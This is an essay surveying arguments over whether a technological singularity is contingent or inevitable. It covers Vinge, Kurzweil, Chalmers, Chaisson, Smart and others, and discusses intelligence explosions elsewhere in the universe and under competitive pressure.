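# Is the Technological Singularity Contingent, or Does It Follow Wherever Technology-Creating Intelligence Arises?

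## What it means to call the singularity contingent or inevitable

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in history that would come when a species creates an intelligence greater than its own and that intelligence becomes the source of further progress. Most people who write about it expect the new intelligence to be a machine. Some think any species able to develop technology will reach a singularity, whatever planet it lives on. Others think a singularity on Earth would result from particular research goals, which people could have chosen differently and can still change.

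In April 1999 Lyle Burkhead asked the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical human enhancement, whether the Singularity would happen regardless of what any particular person did, or was contingent, meaning that it might not happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: LIST: Singularitarians* that it was "absolutely contingent" because a catastrophe could kill everyone first, though he expected a singularity if anyone survived. A contributor who signed as Dan agreed that it was "trivially contingent" for humans, who had enough nuclear weapons to wipe themselves out, but thought that some species was certain to reach it. Jason Spencer (1999) agreed with Dan that it was certain somewhere in the universe, but doubted that it was certain on Earth. Dan Clemmensen (1999) thought it was inevitable and that only its timing was uncertain.

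These writers disagree very little, because Yudkowsky was talking about whether humanity survives, Dan about the whole universe, and Clemmensen about dates. Burkhead's wording invited the confusion, because the two halves of the question are not opposites. An event can be uncertain and still be outside any particular person's control, as a hard winter is. Burkhead explained in a later message that the question was about motivation, and asked why anyone should spend time and money on the singularity if it was going to happen anyway. Clemmensen replied that even a certain event can come sooner or later, and perhaps go better or worse, and that it does little for the people who die before it.

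### What would count as a singularity

The central argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than any human could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". People in AI now call the process behind it "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors.

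The philosopher David Chalmers treats Good's mechanism as the core meaning of "singularity". *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) places it between a loose usage, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. To see how speed could go to infinity, suppose that machine designers need two years of their own working time to double their speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). Physics as currently understood rules that out, though Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit.

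The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge considered the existence of something smarter than a human being essential to the singularity. "The superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993). John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge suspected that he had only normal progress in mind. Vinge saw four ways to get to superhuman intelligence: an intelligent computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, an interface so close that person and machine count as one mind, and biological improvement of the brain.

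The inventor Ray Kurzweil starts from acceleration instead. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes technological change so fast that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He adds that mathematically there is no rupture, because growth rates stay finite. It appears to be one only from the limited perspective of present-day humans.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that all the careful accounts of the singularity combine three elements. Acceleration is growth at a rising pace in some quantity, such as computations per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point that people living before it cannot see past. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, and it may take hours or decades. Superintelligence, in Eden's account, is an intellect so far beyond the human range that IQ tests no longer measure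 anything useful.

Whether the singularity is inevitable depends a good deal on which of these elements the definition requires. The physicist Eric Chaisson, as Eden reports, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but plays down discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the arrival of superintelligence would matter no more than earlier increases in complexity. Someone with that view could think superintelligence certain on every inhabited planet and still say that no singularity will ever happen. A singularity in the strict sense is impossible everywhere, but one in the loose sense is easy to reach, since a species might get there through ordinary industry without anyone trying to build a thinking machine. Vinge's singularity is harder to avoid than one restricted to computers because it has four possible routes instead of one, which Vinge gave as a reason for confidence.

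Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted singularity writers into three schools, focused on accelerating change, unpredictability and the intelligence explosion. The schools' modest claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's curve of computing power smoothly to 2099 is assuming that smarter-than-human minds, once they exist, will neither do anything unforeseeable nor speed the curve up. A long record of acceleration therefore does not by itself show that superhuman minds will cause a break in the trend.

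Vinge's definition best suits a question about other planets because it names a cause that could operate in any technological species, the creation of a greater intelligence, and does not require a particular growth curve or an infinity. Most of the dispute concerns the machine version, in which that intelligence is an artificial superintelligence, far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

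### Chance, history and choice

"Contingent" is just as ambiguous. *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (2022), which is about whether successful science had to reach the results it did, treats contingency as several distinct concepts that differ in what is contingent, what it is contingent on, and how it is contingent.

*Historicity and explanation* (Ereshefsky and Turner, 2019) discusses John Beatty's distinction between an event that is contingent per se, which might not have happened, and an event that is contingent upon an earlier one, which helped to cause it. An event can be contingent in the second sense without being contingent in the first. Microchips depend on the earlier mastery of electricity, but if every technological society is bound to master electricity, that dependence does not make microchips any less certain. So a long list of prerequisites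 shows that something could easily have failed to happen only if the prerequisites themselves were uncertain.

Dependence on choice also differs from dependence on chance, since a coin toss depends on chance but nobody chooses how it lands. People's choices can also add up to a result that hardly any of them could have changed. Ereshefsky and Turner use the philosopher Kim Sterelny's idea of a robust process, whose outcome does not depend on the decisions of specific individuals because institutions and culture constrain how a whole population decides. One of Sterelny's examples is Peter Turchin's theory that all empires go through cycles of chronic instability.

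If a singularity came about in that way, it would depend on many thousands of deliberate decisions by engineers, investors and officials. It would happen even if Burkhead took no part, but a collective decision not to build the machines might still prevent it. "Regardless of what any particular person does" is a much weaker claim than "whatever people do", and it is easy to argue for the weaker claim and think one has established the stronger.

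A result can also be inevitable only once someone chooses to pursue it. Hacking (2000), in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, asks whether any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would reach the same results. If so, the results are inevitable once the question is asked, but people didn't necessarily have to ask it. Similarly, it may be that no society has to try to build a general intelligence, but that every society that tries and succeeds ends up with much the same thing.

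### Eventually, or within a number of years

"Inevitable" also sets no time limit, and Borretti (2026) points out in *On Inevitability* that almost anything will happen over the whole future, including human extinction. Borretti suggests saying "n-inevitable" instead, meaning inevitable within n years. Borretti denies that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, is 5-inevitable, and that superintelligence is 10-inevitable. The essay's main target is the widespread belief that superintelligence is inevitable, which Borretti calls false and blames for a good deal of bad discourse. Borretti also calls it a fallacy to argue that people might as well do something today because it will happen eventually, since the same reasoning implies that anyone who is going to die someday might as well die now.

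Time-indexed inevitability is the claim that something will happen within a stated number of years whatever people choose. Such a claim has the merit that it can turn out false. Among the forecasts that Chalmers collected, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would occur by 2021. Neither happened by the predicted date. Vinge's predicted period, from 2005 to 2030, has not yet ended. No missed date can refute an undated claim of inevitability, which makes it a poor guide to what anyone should do now.

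For species in general, though, "eventually" means more than Borretti's examples suggest, because a species has only until it dies out or loses its technology. A singularity that needs a million years of steady work is not inevitable for a species that lasts ten thousand. So the n that matters on another planet is how long a technological species there keeps its technology, and nobody knows how long that usually is.

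Fisher and Severini (2025) write in *Making AI Inevitable* that anyone taking a position on AI's long-term effect has to answer three questions without scientific proof, one of which is what time frame to consider. They also separate "strong transformationalists", who hold that AI will inevitably transform society, from "weak" ones, who call this likely. Vinge and Kurzweil are strong transformationalists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak one, because he makes the outcome depend on technological development continuing and superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thinks are probable but not guaranteed.

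### How often intelligence arises, and what follows it

Dan's 1999 answer conflated two largely unrelated questions. One is how often evolution produces a technology-creating intelligence. According to Kurzweil, such a species differs from other tool-using animals because it uses its existing tools to make new ones and records each stage, so its powers grow without changes to its genes. The other question is what happens to such a species afterwards. Vinge raised it in a 1983 essay quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*: "Something drastic happens to a species when it reaches our stage".

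A rare event can still reliably lead to another. Large meteorite impacts, for example, are rare but nearly always leave craters. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) saw no indication that intelligence had evolved this far anywhere else, which is consistent with his belief that a singularity follows once it does.

The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the universe contains 1,000 technology-creating species and that each independently has a 1% chance of a singularity. The probability that at least one of them has one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. Dan would be right that a singularity is practically certain to happen somewhere, but about 99 species in 100 would never have one. Now suppose that humans are the only such species and that their chance is 95%. A singularity somewhere is then slightly less likely than before, but technology-creating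 intelligence is very likely to lead to one. The singularity is a general pattern if most such species would reach it whatever their particular history, and that depends on the chance per species, not on the number of species.

That chance is the product of several others. A species has to get from cumulative toolmaking to computing, from computing to machines of human-level intelligence, and from those machines to runaway improvement. Ereshefsky and Turner describe how the philosopher Eric Desjardins multiplies the probabilities of the branches in such a sequence. If two branches each have a probability of 0.5, the outcome at the end has a probability of 0.25. Here is the same calculation for a technological species, again with invented numbers.

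| Link | Invented probability, given the stage before | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative toolmaking to computing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Computing to human-level machines | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Human-level machines to runaway improvement | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Each link has a probability of at least one half, yet only one species in five completes all three. For nine in ten to do so, each link would need a probability of about 0.965, which is a lot to assume about a process that nobody has observed from start to finish.

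Humans already have computers, so with the same numbers their chance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, twice that of a random species that has only begun to accumulate tools. One can therefore consistently expect a singularity on Earth and doubt that it is a general pattern. Progress in today's AI laboratories is evidence only about the later links.

This kind of arithmetic can also make an outcome look too unlikely. Anyone who feels obliged to leave some doubt at every step can make almost any outcome look improbable by splitting the chain into more steps. A chain also describes only one path. If biological enhancement gave the same species an independent 0.3 chance of producing superhuman minds, the chance of producing them by either path would rise from 0.2 to 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44.

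Chalmers also argues in a chain, but it begins later. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; it will lead to AI more intelligent than any human; and that will lead to superintelligence. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and qualifies every step with "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. The examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention, and Chalmers thinks that facts about AI alone cannot rule them out. The definition deliberately leaves out other obstacles, because if every possible obstacle counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be close to trivial. For instance, if human-level machines lacked the ability to design better ones, that would make a premise false rather than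 count as a defeater. Because every premise assumes the absence of defeaters, a reader could accept them all and still call the singularity contingent in the sense that worried Burkhead.

The main answers differ on which step towards a singularity, if any, is likely to fail. On the general-pattern view, nearly any technology-creating species that lasts long enough will reach a singularity. On the default view, competition drives a civilisation towards one unless a catastrophe or a lasting decision stops it. Those who think it depends on research goals hold that human-level machines and their successors will arrive only if people try to build them, which a technological society need not do. Sceptics of the intelligence explosion, such as Thorstad (2024), doubt the last step and expect progress to level off before machines become vastly more intelligent than their makers.

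## The view that technology-creating intelligence leads to a singularity on any planet

Planets with life would differ in their animals, continents and histories, so anyone who expects a singularity on all of them needs a cause that does not depend on these details. Kurzweil proposes evolution as that cause. He holds that every evolutionary process accelerates, that technology continues evolution, and that people will eventually apply technology to the thinking that produces it.

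### Kurzweil's argument from evolution

The argument begins with a feedback loop in which each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses to progress in less time. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he adds that an evolutionary process is open to its surroundings, so it can draw new variety from the disorder around it while keeping the order it already has. By "order" he means how well the information in a process fits its purpose, which in biology is survival. He concludes that order grows exponentially, that is, by a constant factor in each unit of time.

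Kurzweil gives two reasons to expect the growth to continue. First, success attracts resources. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, but by 2005 its revenue was more than a trillion dollars and its research budgets had grown accordingly. Second, when one method reaches its limit, a different one replaces it. He expected the shrinking of transistors to reach its limit by 2019.

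*The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005) applies this to the history of the universe, dividing it into epochs that each use the previous epoch's information processing to create something new.

| Epoch | Where the information is | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures | DNA |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns | Technology |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software | Mastery of biology's methods, including human intelligence |
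| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Biology's methods, built into technology | Vastly greater intelligence, mostly nonbiological |
| 6. The universe "wakes up" | Matter and energy throughout the universe | |

The first four epochs have already begun. Kurzweil puts the start of the singularity in the fifth. In 2005, he expected that epoch to begin within several decades.

The fourth epoch needed a species with both rational thought and a thumb that could grip. Animal tool use falls short of technology in Kurzweil's sense because it does not build on itself. A chimpanzee can strip a twig to fish for termites, but the twig does not help it make a better tool, whereas a smith can use a hammer to make a better hammer. The record that a technological species keeps serves the same function as DNA, which stores the results of biological evolution's experiments. Because this record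 is in effect a second system of inheritance, Kurzweil treats technology as a new evolutionary process and not just as clever behaviour within the old one.

The new process is much faster. *The Six Epochs* estimates that the most advanced mammals gained about a cubic inch of brain matter every hundred thousand years, while computers were doubling their capacity roughly every year. Kurzweil grants that intelligence depends on more than brain size or computing capacity.

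Tools improve while the brain that designs them stays much the same, so the brain eventually limits progress. Kurzweil notes that the basic operations of neurons are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits, that the brain is limited to about a hundred trillion connections, and that people pass on knowledge slowly, through language, while a machine can copy a skill from another machine. Progress can therefore keep accelerating only if some of the thinking moves out of the brain. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. They would do a millennium of work in a year, including work on making themselves even more intelligent.

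Kurzweil expects people to merge with this technology and insists that the resulting civilisation would remain human. But he expects the nonbiological part of its intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of this century. That would be a singularity by Vinge's definition whether or not the new minds thought of themselves as human.

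If Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds for any evolutionary process, it holds on any planet with life. That is a large assumption, because the evidence for the law comes from one planet. Building on earlier results does not guarantee acceleration, because each improvement may also make the next one harder to find. If each stage makes searchers twice as capable but the remaining discoveries twice as hard, the pace stays the same. Kurzweil infers from the history of technology on Earth that a new method will always appear when the old one is exhausted, but the feedback loop does not explain why it should.

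The table also traces only the lineage that led to computers, so every row leads to the next. Most lineages that have DNA never evolved brains, and of the many that have brains, only one builds computers. A planet can still produce computers despite those odds because millions of species evolve side by side and only one has to succeed. But only one species on Earth has reached the fourth row, and if it stops or dies out, no other is already halfway to the fifth. The success of the earlier transitions is therefore weaker evidence about the last one than the table suggests.

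### Technology as a chapter in a planet's history

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) treats the arrival of technology as "a pivotal event in the history of the planet". A speaker in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) took up the phrase and agreed that technology has become an extension of evolution, but connected the idea with a long religious faith in technology. Freemasons, for example, were prominent among the pioneers of American canals, railroads and aviation. The speaker thought very few such visions would come true, and that they appeal to people who no longer believe in progress in politics or the arts but can still see it in inventions. This may well explain the story's popularity, but it has no bearing on whether the story is true, a question the speaker expressly set aside.

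Planetary scientists have proposed a stage of this kind in a planet's history that does not involve a singularity. Geologists divide Earth's past into four eons, the latest of which, the Phanerozoic, began about 540 million years ago, when animals became abundant. In *Earth in Human Hands* (2016), the astrobiologist David Grinspoon suggested that a fifth may be starting, the Sapiezoic, in which thinking beings become a lasting part of the way the planet works. Grinspoon's definition requires a species that understands its effect on its planet and manages that effect deliberately. Altering the climate by accident is not enough, since bacteria once changed the whole atmosphere without knowing it.

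Adam Frank, Grinspoon and Sara Walker developed the idea in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (2022). They define planetary intelligence as the acquisition and use of collective knowledge on the scale of a whole planet, integrated into the workings of its air, water and life. They describe four stages, beginning with an immature biosphere, in which life has little influence on the planet, and then a mature biosphere, in which life helps to keep the planet habitable. Earth is now in the third stage, an immature technosphere, where a global system of technology disrupts the natural systems it depends on. In the fourth, a mature technosphere, technology would help to sustain those systems.

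A mature technosphere might include superintelligent machines, but it could equally consist of ordinary people with good instruments, sensible institutions and a stable climate. The chapter opens as Kurzweil's fourth epoch does, with a species whose technology transforms its planet, but its successful ending is a civilisation that lasts. The scheme does not require greater-than-human intelligence.

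An outside observer could detect the start of a planet's technological stage from physical signs. One sign would be industrial gases such as chlorofluorocarbons, which nature does not produce in any quantity. Another is energy use. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, proposes "energy rate density", the energy that passes through a system each second divided by the system's mass, as a measure of complexity for everything from galaxies to aircraft. The Sun is very bright but so massive that its energy rate density is only about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A 70-kilogram adult who eats about 2,700 kilocalories a day has a value of about 2 watts per kilogram, and the human brain about 15.

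For societies, Chaisson divides all the energy people use, not just food, by the mass of their bodies. Hunter-gatherers used about 3 watts per kilogram, early farmers about 10, and people in the most developed countries use about 200. Most of this more than sixtyfold increase came within the last ten thousand years, while human bodies hardly changed. The increase is a good physical sign of Kurzweil's second system of inheritance.

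Chaisson's measure of complexity, power per kilogram, is a poor guide to whether a planet will produce thinking machines. By his figures, a laptop runs at about 28 watts per kilogram and a family car at about 100, which places both above the human brain. Chaisson himself says that the measure concerns complexity and that a laptop is not more intelligent than its owner. A civilization could keep raising its score by building more powerful engines without ever making a machine that thinks.

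### John Smart's developmental argument

The futurist John Smart makes a more explicit claim about other planets. In a 2021 essay for the website Centauri Dreams, he distinguishes evolutionary processes, which are experimental and branch unpredictably, from developmental processes, which converge on the same forms every time. Living things have both. Identical twins, for example, have their organs in the same places but different fingerprints.

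Smart thinks that the universe has both too. Intelligent life on each planet would be unique in its details but pass through the same stages. One of these is accelerating change, which Smart calls particularly obvious even though there is still no science of it. Another is postbiological life, meaning machines that are smarter, more stable and more ethical than any living thing could be. Smart believes this inevitably develops on all Earthlike planets, which he presumes are everywhere. According to *The Six Epochs*, he regards the singularity as the result of "MEST compression", in which the leading systems use less and less matter, energy, space and time.

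If the singularity were a developmental outcome, it would not depend on local accidents, as the general-pattern view requires. But embryos develop predictably because their genes come from a long line of ancestors that all grew up successfully enough to reproduce. Planets have no ancestors, so this explanation does not apply to them.

Smart's answer is that the universe might have developmental tendencies, because selection could have built them in if universes replicate within a larger multiverse. Vidal (2009), a philosopher who founded a research community with Smart to study evolution and development on every scale, introduces one version of this idea in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe*. The physicist Lee Smolin had proposed that universes reproduce through black holes, and the mathematician Louis Crane conjectured that advanced civilisations will want to make black holes.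 If both are right, universes that reliably produce such civilisations have more offspring, and technological intelligence is part of a universe's life cycle. Vidal reports, however, that Crane is now more interested in black holes as a source of energy.

Even if all of this is true, selection would favour whatever makes black holes, which need not be a superintelligence. Nobody has observed a universe reproducing, and astronomers may never be able to check claims about other universes, though they may one day be able to check the argument's conclusion about planets.

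Smart concedes that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs", though he thinks they are worth stating and arguing. A reader named Alex raised several objections under the essay, including one about Smart's observation that adults behave more predictably than children. Alex attributed this to culture, arguing that if development explained it, people everywhere would end up alike, whereas their beliefs and behaviour depend heavily on where they grew up. Smart answered that culture adds variety on top of a developmental plan, and that old people are creatures of habit in every society.

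Smart's reply is plausible for people, but only because psychologists have watched so many of them grow old. There is no comparable evidence for civilisations. Distinguishing a developmental process from an evolutionary one requires observing it more than once and comparing the results, but only one technological civilisation is known, and its history is not over.

Alex also asked what happens to the theory if climate change causes civilisation to collapse, given that Western Europe took more than a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome. Smart doubts that climate change threatens human survival, and argues that Rome's institutions fell but civilisation as a network hardly did. That may be true, but a network surviving the loss of one part is little evidence of how it would fare in a disaster that hits every part at once, which is easier to cause in a society with global technology.

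### Chaisson's many singularities

Chaisson also thinks something like a singularity is coming, but he explains it without ancestral universes. He is sceptical of physics that relies on a multiverse, for which he sees no direct evidence. In his account, complex systems arise naturally where energy flows through matter at a rate high enough to sustain them but not so high that it breaks them apart. Energy rate density has risen over nearly 14 billion years, from galaxies and stars through plants and animals to societies and machines. Chaisson considers it "inevitable, indeed quite ordinary" that something will replace humanity as the most complex system known.

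Chaisson disagrees with Kurzweil about how much this matters. He uses "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone, such as the first stars and galaxies, the origin of life, the first multicellular organisms, the Cambrian explosion of animal life and the birth of language. He suggests that people see the technological singularity as unique because it may affect them.

The disagreement is partly about words, but the broader definition is also easier to meet. Vinge's singularity requires a greater intelligence that takes over as the source of progress. Chaisson's milestone could consist of complex machines that coexist with people much as animals do with plants, which he thinks is quite possible. He says his data are not accurate enough to tell whether machines will supplant humanity. So although he calls the technological singularity real and near, he is not predicting the event Vinge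 had in mind.

Chaisson also insists that evolution is not a predictive science, because chance always works together with necessity. This is consistent with his belief that humanity will inevitably be replaced if he means only that something more complex will replace it, and that nobody can say what. On that reading, rising complexity is a general pattern, but superintelligence may or may not be part of it.

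Chaisson's data are even consistent with the rise stopping on a particular planet. Each type of system tends to gain energy rate density quickly and then level off, and the overall curve keeps rising only because new types appear. He writes that humans and machines may each be slowing down already, even though the two together are still accelerating. He adds that most complex systems have gone extinct. A civilisation elsewhere might also level off and never be replaced, and Chaisson sees no goal in cosmic evolution that would prevent this.

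### A common outcome reached by an accidental path

In *The Universe Learning Itself*, Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025) take a position between chance and necessity. They describe cosmic history using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time, and the concept of an attractor, a state or pattern of behaviour that a system approaches from many different starting points. Just as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, planets with very different histories might be heading for the same kind of outcome.

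Singh and colleagues think that many ingredients of intelligence are generic. Modular parts, layers built from simpler layers, and feedback that corrects errors appear repeatedly in nature. On a planet with a long-lasting source of energy, rich chemistry and evolution, it may be no surprise if some lineages learn to predict and plan. Once a species has mathematics and formal computation, programmable computers and machine learning may also be favoured, because they are efficient ways to search huge numbers of possibilities with limited resources.

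Earth's path, however, was full of accidents. It ran through carbon chemistry, one lineage of primates, symbolic language, the industrial revolution, semiconductors and economic incentives for large-scale computing. With a different mass extinction, it might have gone very differently. Singh and colleagues allow that the path could be accidental even if the outcome was not, since one class of outcome may have many possible materials and histories. A long list of accidents therefore doesn't prove that the outcome was accidental, just as a marble's route to the bottom of a bowl may depend on every small bump even though it would have reached the bottom by another route.

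Whether there really is such a bowl is another matter, and they call it an open question whether outcomes of this class are typical. Their own equations show how much is still missing. They describe a society by its current state, z, which includes such things as its wealth and infrastructure, and by its rules, θ, which include its institutions and learning algorithms. Each changes in a way that depends on both:

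dz/dt = F(z, θ) and dθ/dt = G(z, θ)

The second equation represents a society's ability to rewrite the rules by which it changes, as when engineers use one generation of computers to design the next. This is a more general form of Kurzweil's feedback loop. But the equations are equally compatible with runaway growth, a steady state, endless cycles and collapse, depending on F and G. Singh and colleagues do not specify F and G for any civilisation, and they describe their aim as conceptual rather than predictive.

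Their class of outcomes is also very broad. One candidate they give is systems that learn layered models of their environment and use them to plan. Human brains already do that, so a planet could belong to the class without having any computers. Machine learning is a narrower class, and superintelligence is narrower still. Evidence that the broad class is common would therefore not show that singularities are common.

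### How the chapter ends

Even if technology begins a new stage in the history of any planet where it appears, it does not follow that the stage ends in a singularity. Earth's atmosphere first gained lasting oxygen more than two billion years ago. The oxygen made large, active animals possible, but they took well over a billion years to appear. Someone who saw the oxygen arrive would have been right to call it a new stage, but could not have deduced from it that such animals would evolve.

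The missing premise is that a technology-creating species will use its technology to improve intelligence before it dies out or gives up, and will succeed well enough for the resulting minds to take over the work of improvement. The species must be able to do this, want to do it and have enough time. For the conclusion to hold on any planet, the ability, desire and time must follow from being a technological species, not from some peculiarity of humans.

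Frank, Grinspoon and Walker do not supply that premise, and their account of a mature technosphere does not need it. Chaisson describes a tendency towards complexity, which is weaker than the premise. He also says that people could not halt the growth of machines, but he bases this on the rising curves, which describe what has happened so far and do not show what a civilisation is unable to refuse. Singh and colleagues give reasons why learning machines might be favoured and leave the rest open. Smart asserts the conclusion for every Earthlike planet, but the premise would follow from his theory only if planets develop as embryos do.

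Kurzweil comes closest to arguing for this view. He holds that technology will master the methods of the brain, after which intelligence will no longer have a fixed capacity. As for motive, *The Six Epochs* describes humanity as "the species that inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach". But this describes humans, and an intelligent species elsewhere might keep improving its tools for its own comfort without wanting them to surpass it. Kurzweil also gives an economic reason. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that people would have to repeal "basic realities of economic competition" to stop computer technology. Competition could push a species towards superintelligence even if most of its members would prefer to stop, but only on planets where the rivals cannot agree to stop together.

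## The view that competition makes a singularity the default outcome

The argument from competition requires only rivals who could each build a superintelligence and are afraid to let anyone else have it first. It does not depend on Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns or Smart's theory of cosmic development.

### Vinge's conditional

Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), another version of the same paper, adds that customs forbidding such advances would fail for the same reason as laws.

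Competition can only push people to build what is technically possible, and Vinge took seriously the chance that a singularity is not. At a 1992 workshop held by the Thinking Machines Corporation on how to build a machine that thinks, most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been too weak by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge thought, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work, and no singularity would follow.

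Competition would also undermine measures milder than a ban, such as building safety rules into a superhuman machine. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to work would leave the machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competitors would favour the more dangerous kind. A complete ban would have to cover much ordinary work too, because better networks and interfaces can also lead to superhuman intelligence. Vinge noted that the people who develop them often don't recognise this.

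The reasoning resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory. Suppose two powers each decide whether to build a superintelligence. The table gives invented scores for how good each result is for one of the two powers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Build | 4 | 2 |

Each power does better by building whatever its rival does, scoring 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds. Both therefore build and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

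But the governments Vinge describes fear the machine itself. If a superintelligence would be almost as dangerous to its builder as to everyone else, building alone might score 2 instead of 4. Each power would then do best to hold back if its rival holds back (3 beats 2) and to build if its rival builds (2 beats 1). Mutual restraint could last if each could check on the other. Vinge's conclusion therefore holds only if rivals would rather win than have nobody build the machine, or if they cannot trust each other.

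Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. The consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent greater-than-human AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to create it first. This reasoning compares an American machine with a foreign one and leaves out the possibility that neither country builds one. The omission makes no difference with the original scores, since building is better in any case, but with the revised scores it removes the best available result.

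### Kurzweil's profitable steps

Kurzweil considers economic competition the main force behind technology. He expects machines of human-level intelligence and beyond to result from "millions of small advances", each of which makes economic sense by itself. His version of the view therefore doesn't require an arms race or anyone aiming at superintelligence.

Kurzweil's example is speech-recognition software, which one of his companies sold. Each slightly more intelligent version was worth more to customers, and sales rose. The previous version then sold for perhaps a quarter of the current one's price, and the company could not give away a version two generations old. The three main surviving competitors kept their software at nearly the same level of intelligence, while a few companies that failed to keep up went out of business. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that tens of thousands of projects were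 advancing machine intelligence in small ways like this, so he thought that only an end to economic competition could stop the process.

Kurzweil was partly answering the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had proposed giving up some of the most dangerous technologies. Kurzweil replied that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide" for a company or nation. He also argued that if people abandoned a whole field, development would go underground, and the least responsible practitioners would have all the expertise. But he accepted what he called "fine grained" relinquishment. For instance, he supported a proposed guideline under which nanotechnologists, who aim to build things atom by atom, would agree not to develop anything that can copy itself in a natural environment.

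By accepting that guideline, Kurzweil allows that some prohibitions could survive competition. His argument is strongest if ordinary products develop into superintelligence so gradually that there is no clear place to draw a line. If the last stage instead requires a separate and expensive project, such as putting machines in charge of designing their successors, a society could forbid that project and still allow products like speech recognition.

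A long series of profitable improvements can also end before it reaches the limit of what is technically possible. Airliners became faster for decades and then settled just below the speed of sound, because flying faster cost more than most passengers would pay. Greater intelligence may remain worth its price for longer than greater speed did, since nearly every industry can use it. Still, we cannot tell from sales of past versions how much more intelligence customers will pay for.

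### A course fixed by physics and incentives

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, extend the argument from AI to technology in general. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to speed up the automation of work. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least to a first approximation, so people will develop much the same technologies in much the same order whatever they choose now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and reject the common image of a captain steering a ship. Barriers can delay the water, but it will still reach the valley floor.

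Physical constraints determine which inventions must come before others. For example, nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues support their thesis with cases of simultaneous invention and of failed bans. They apply it to AI by arguing that systems able to do whole jobs will displace tools that only assist workers.

Prerequisites determine only the order of inventions, not how quickly they follow one another. European craftsmen ground lenses for spectacles for about three centuries before anyone made a telescope. The argument therefore depends mostly on incentives. Barnett and colleagues say that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. This is a narrower claim than saying people have no control over technology. They also concede that people can delay or regulate the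 use of such a technology. For a species with limited time left, a long enough delay amounts to prevention.

The predicted outcome is the automation of virtually all human jobs, which is not yet a singularity. Those jobs include AI research, so automating them would presumably start the process that Good described, but it might still level off. Mechanize stands to gain if people believe the thesis, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it does not show that it is wrong.

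Even if people are bound to develop every possible technology, they may still influence when each one arrives. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and notes that this makes sense even if a plausible form of technological determinism is true. Vinge likewise treated the singularity as inevitable but thought people had limited freedom to set its initial conditions. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can start, and admitted that it may not be clear which push is right.

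### Whether other species would compete

Vinge called the singularity an inevitable consequence of "humans' natural competitiveness" and of the possibilities inherent in technology. Human competitiveness is a fact about one species, so the argument applies to other planets only if there is further reason to think that their inhabitants would compete too.

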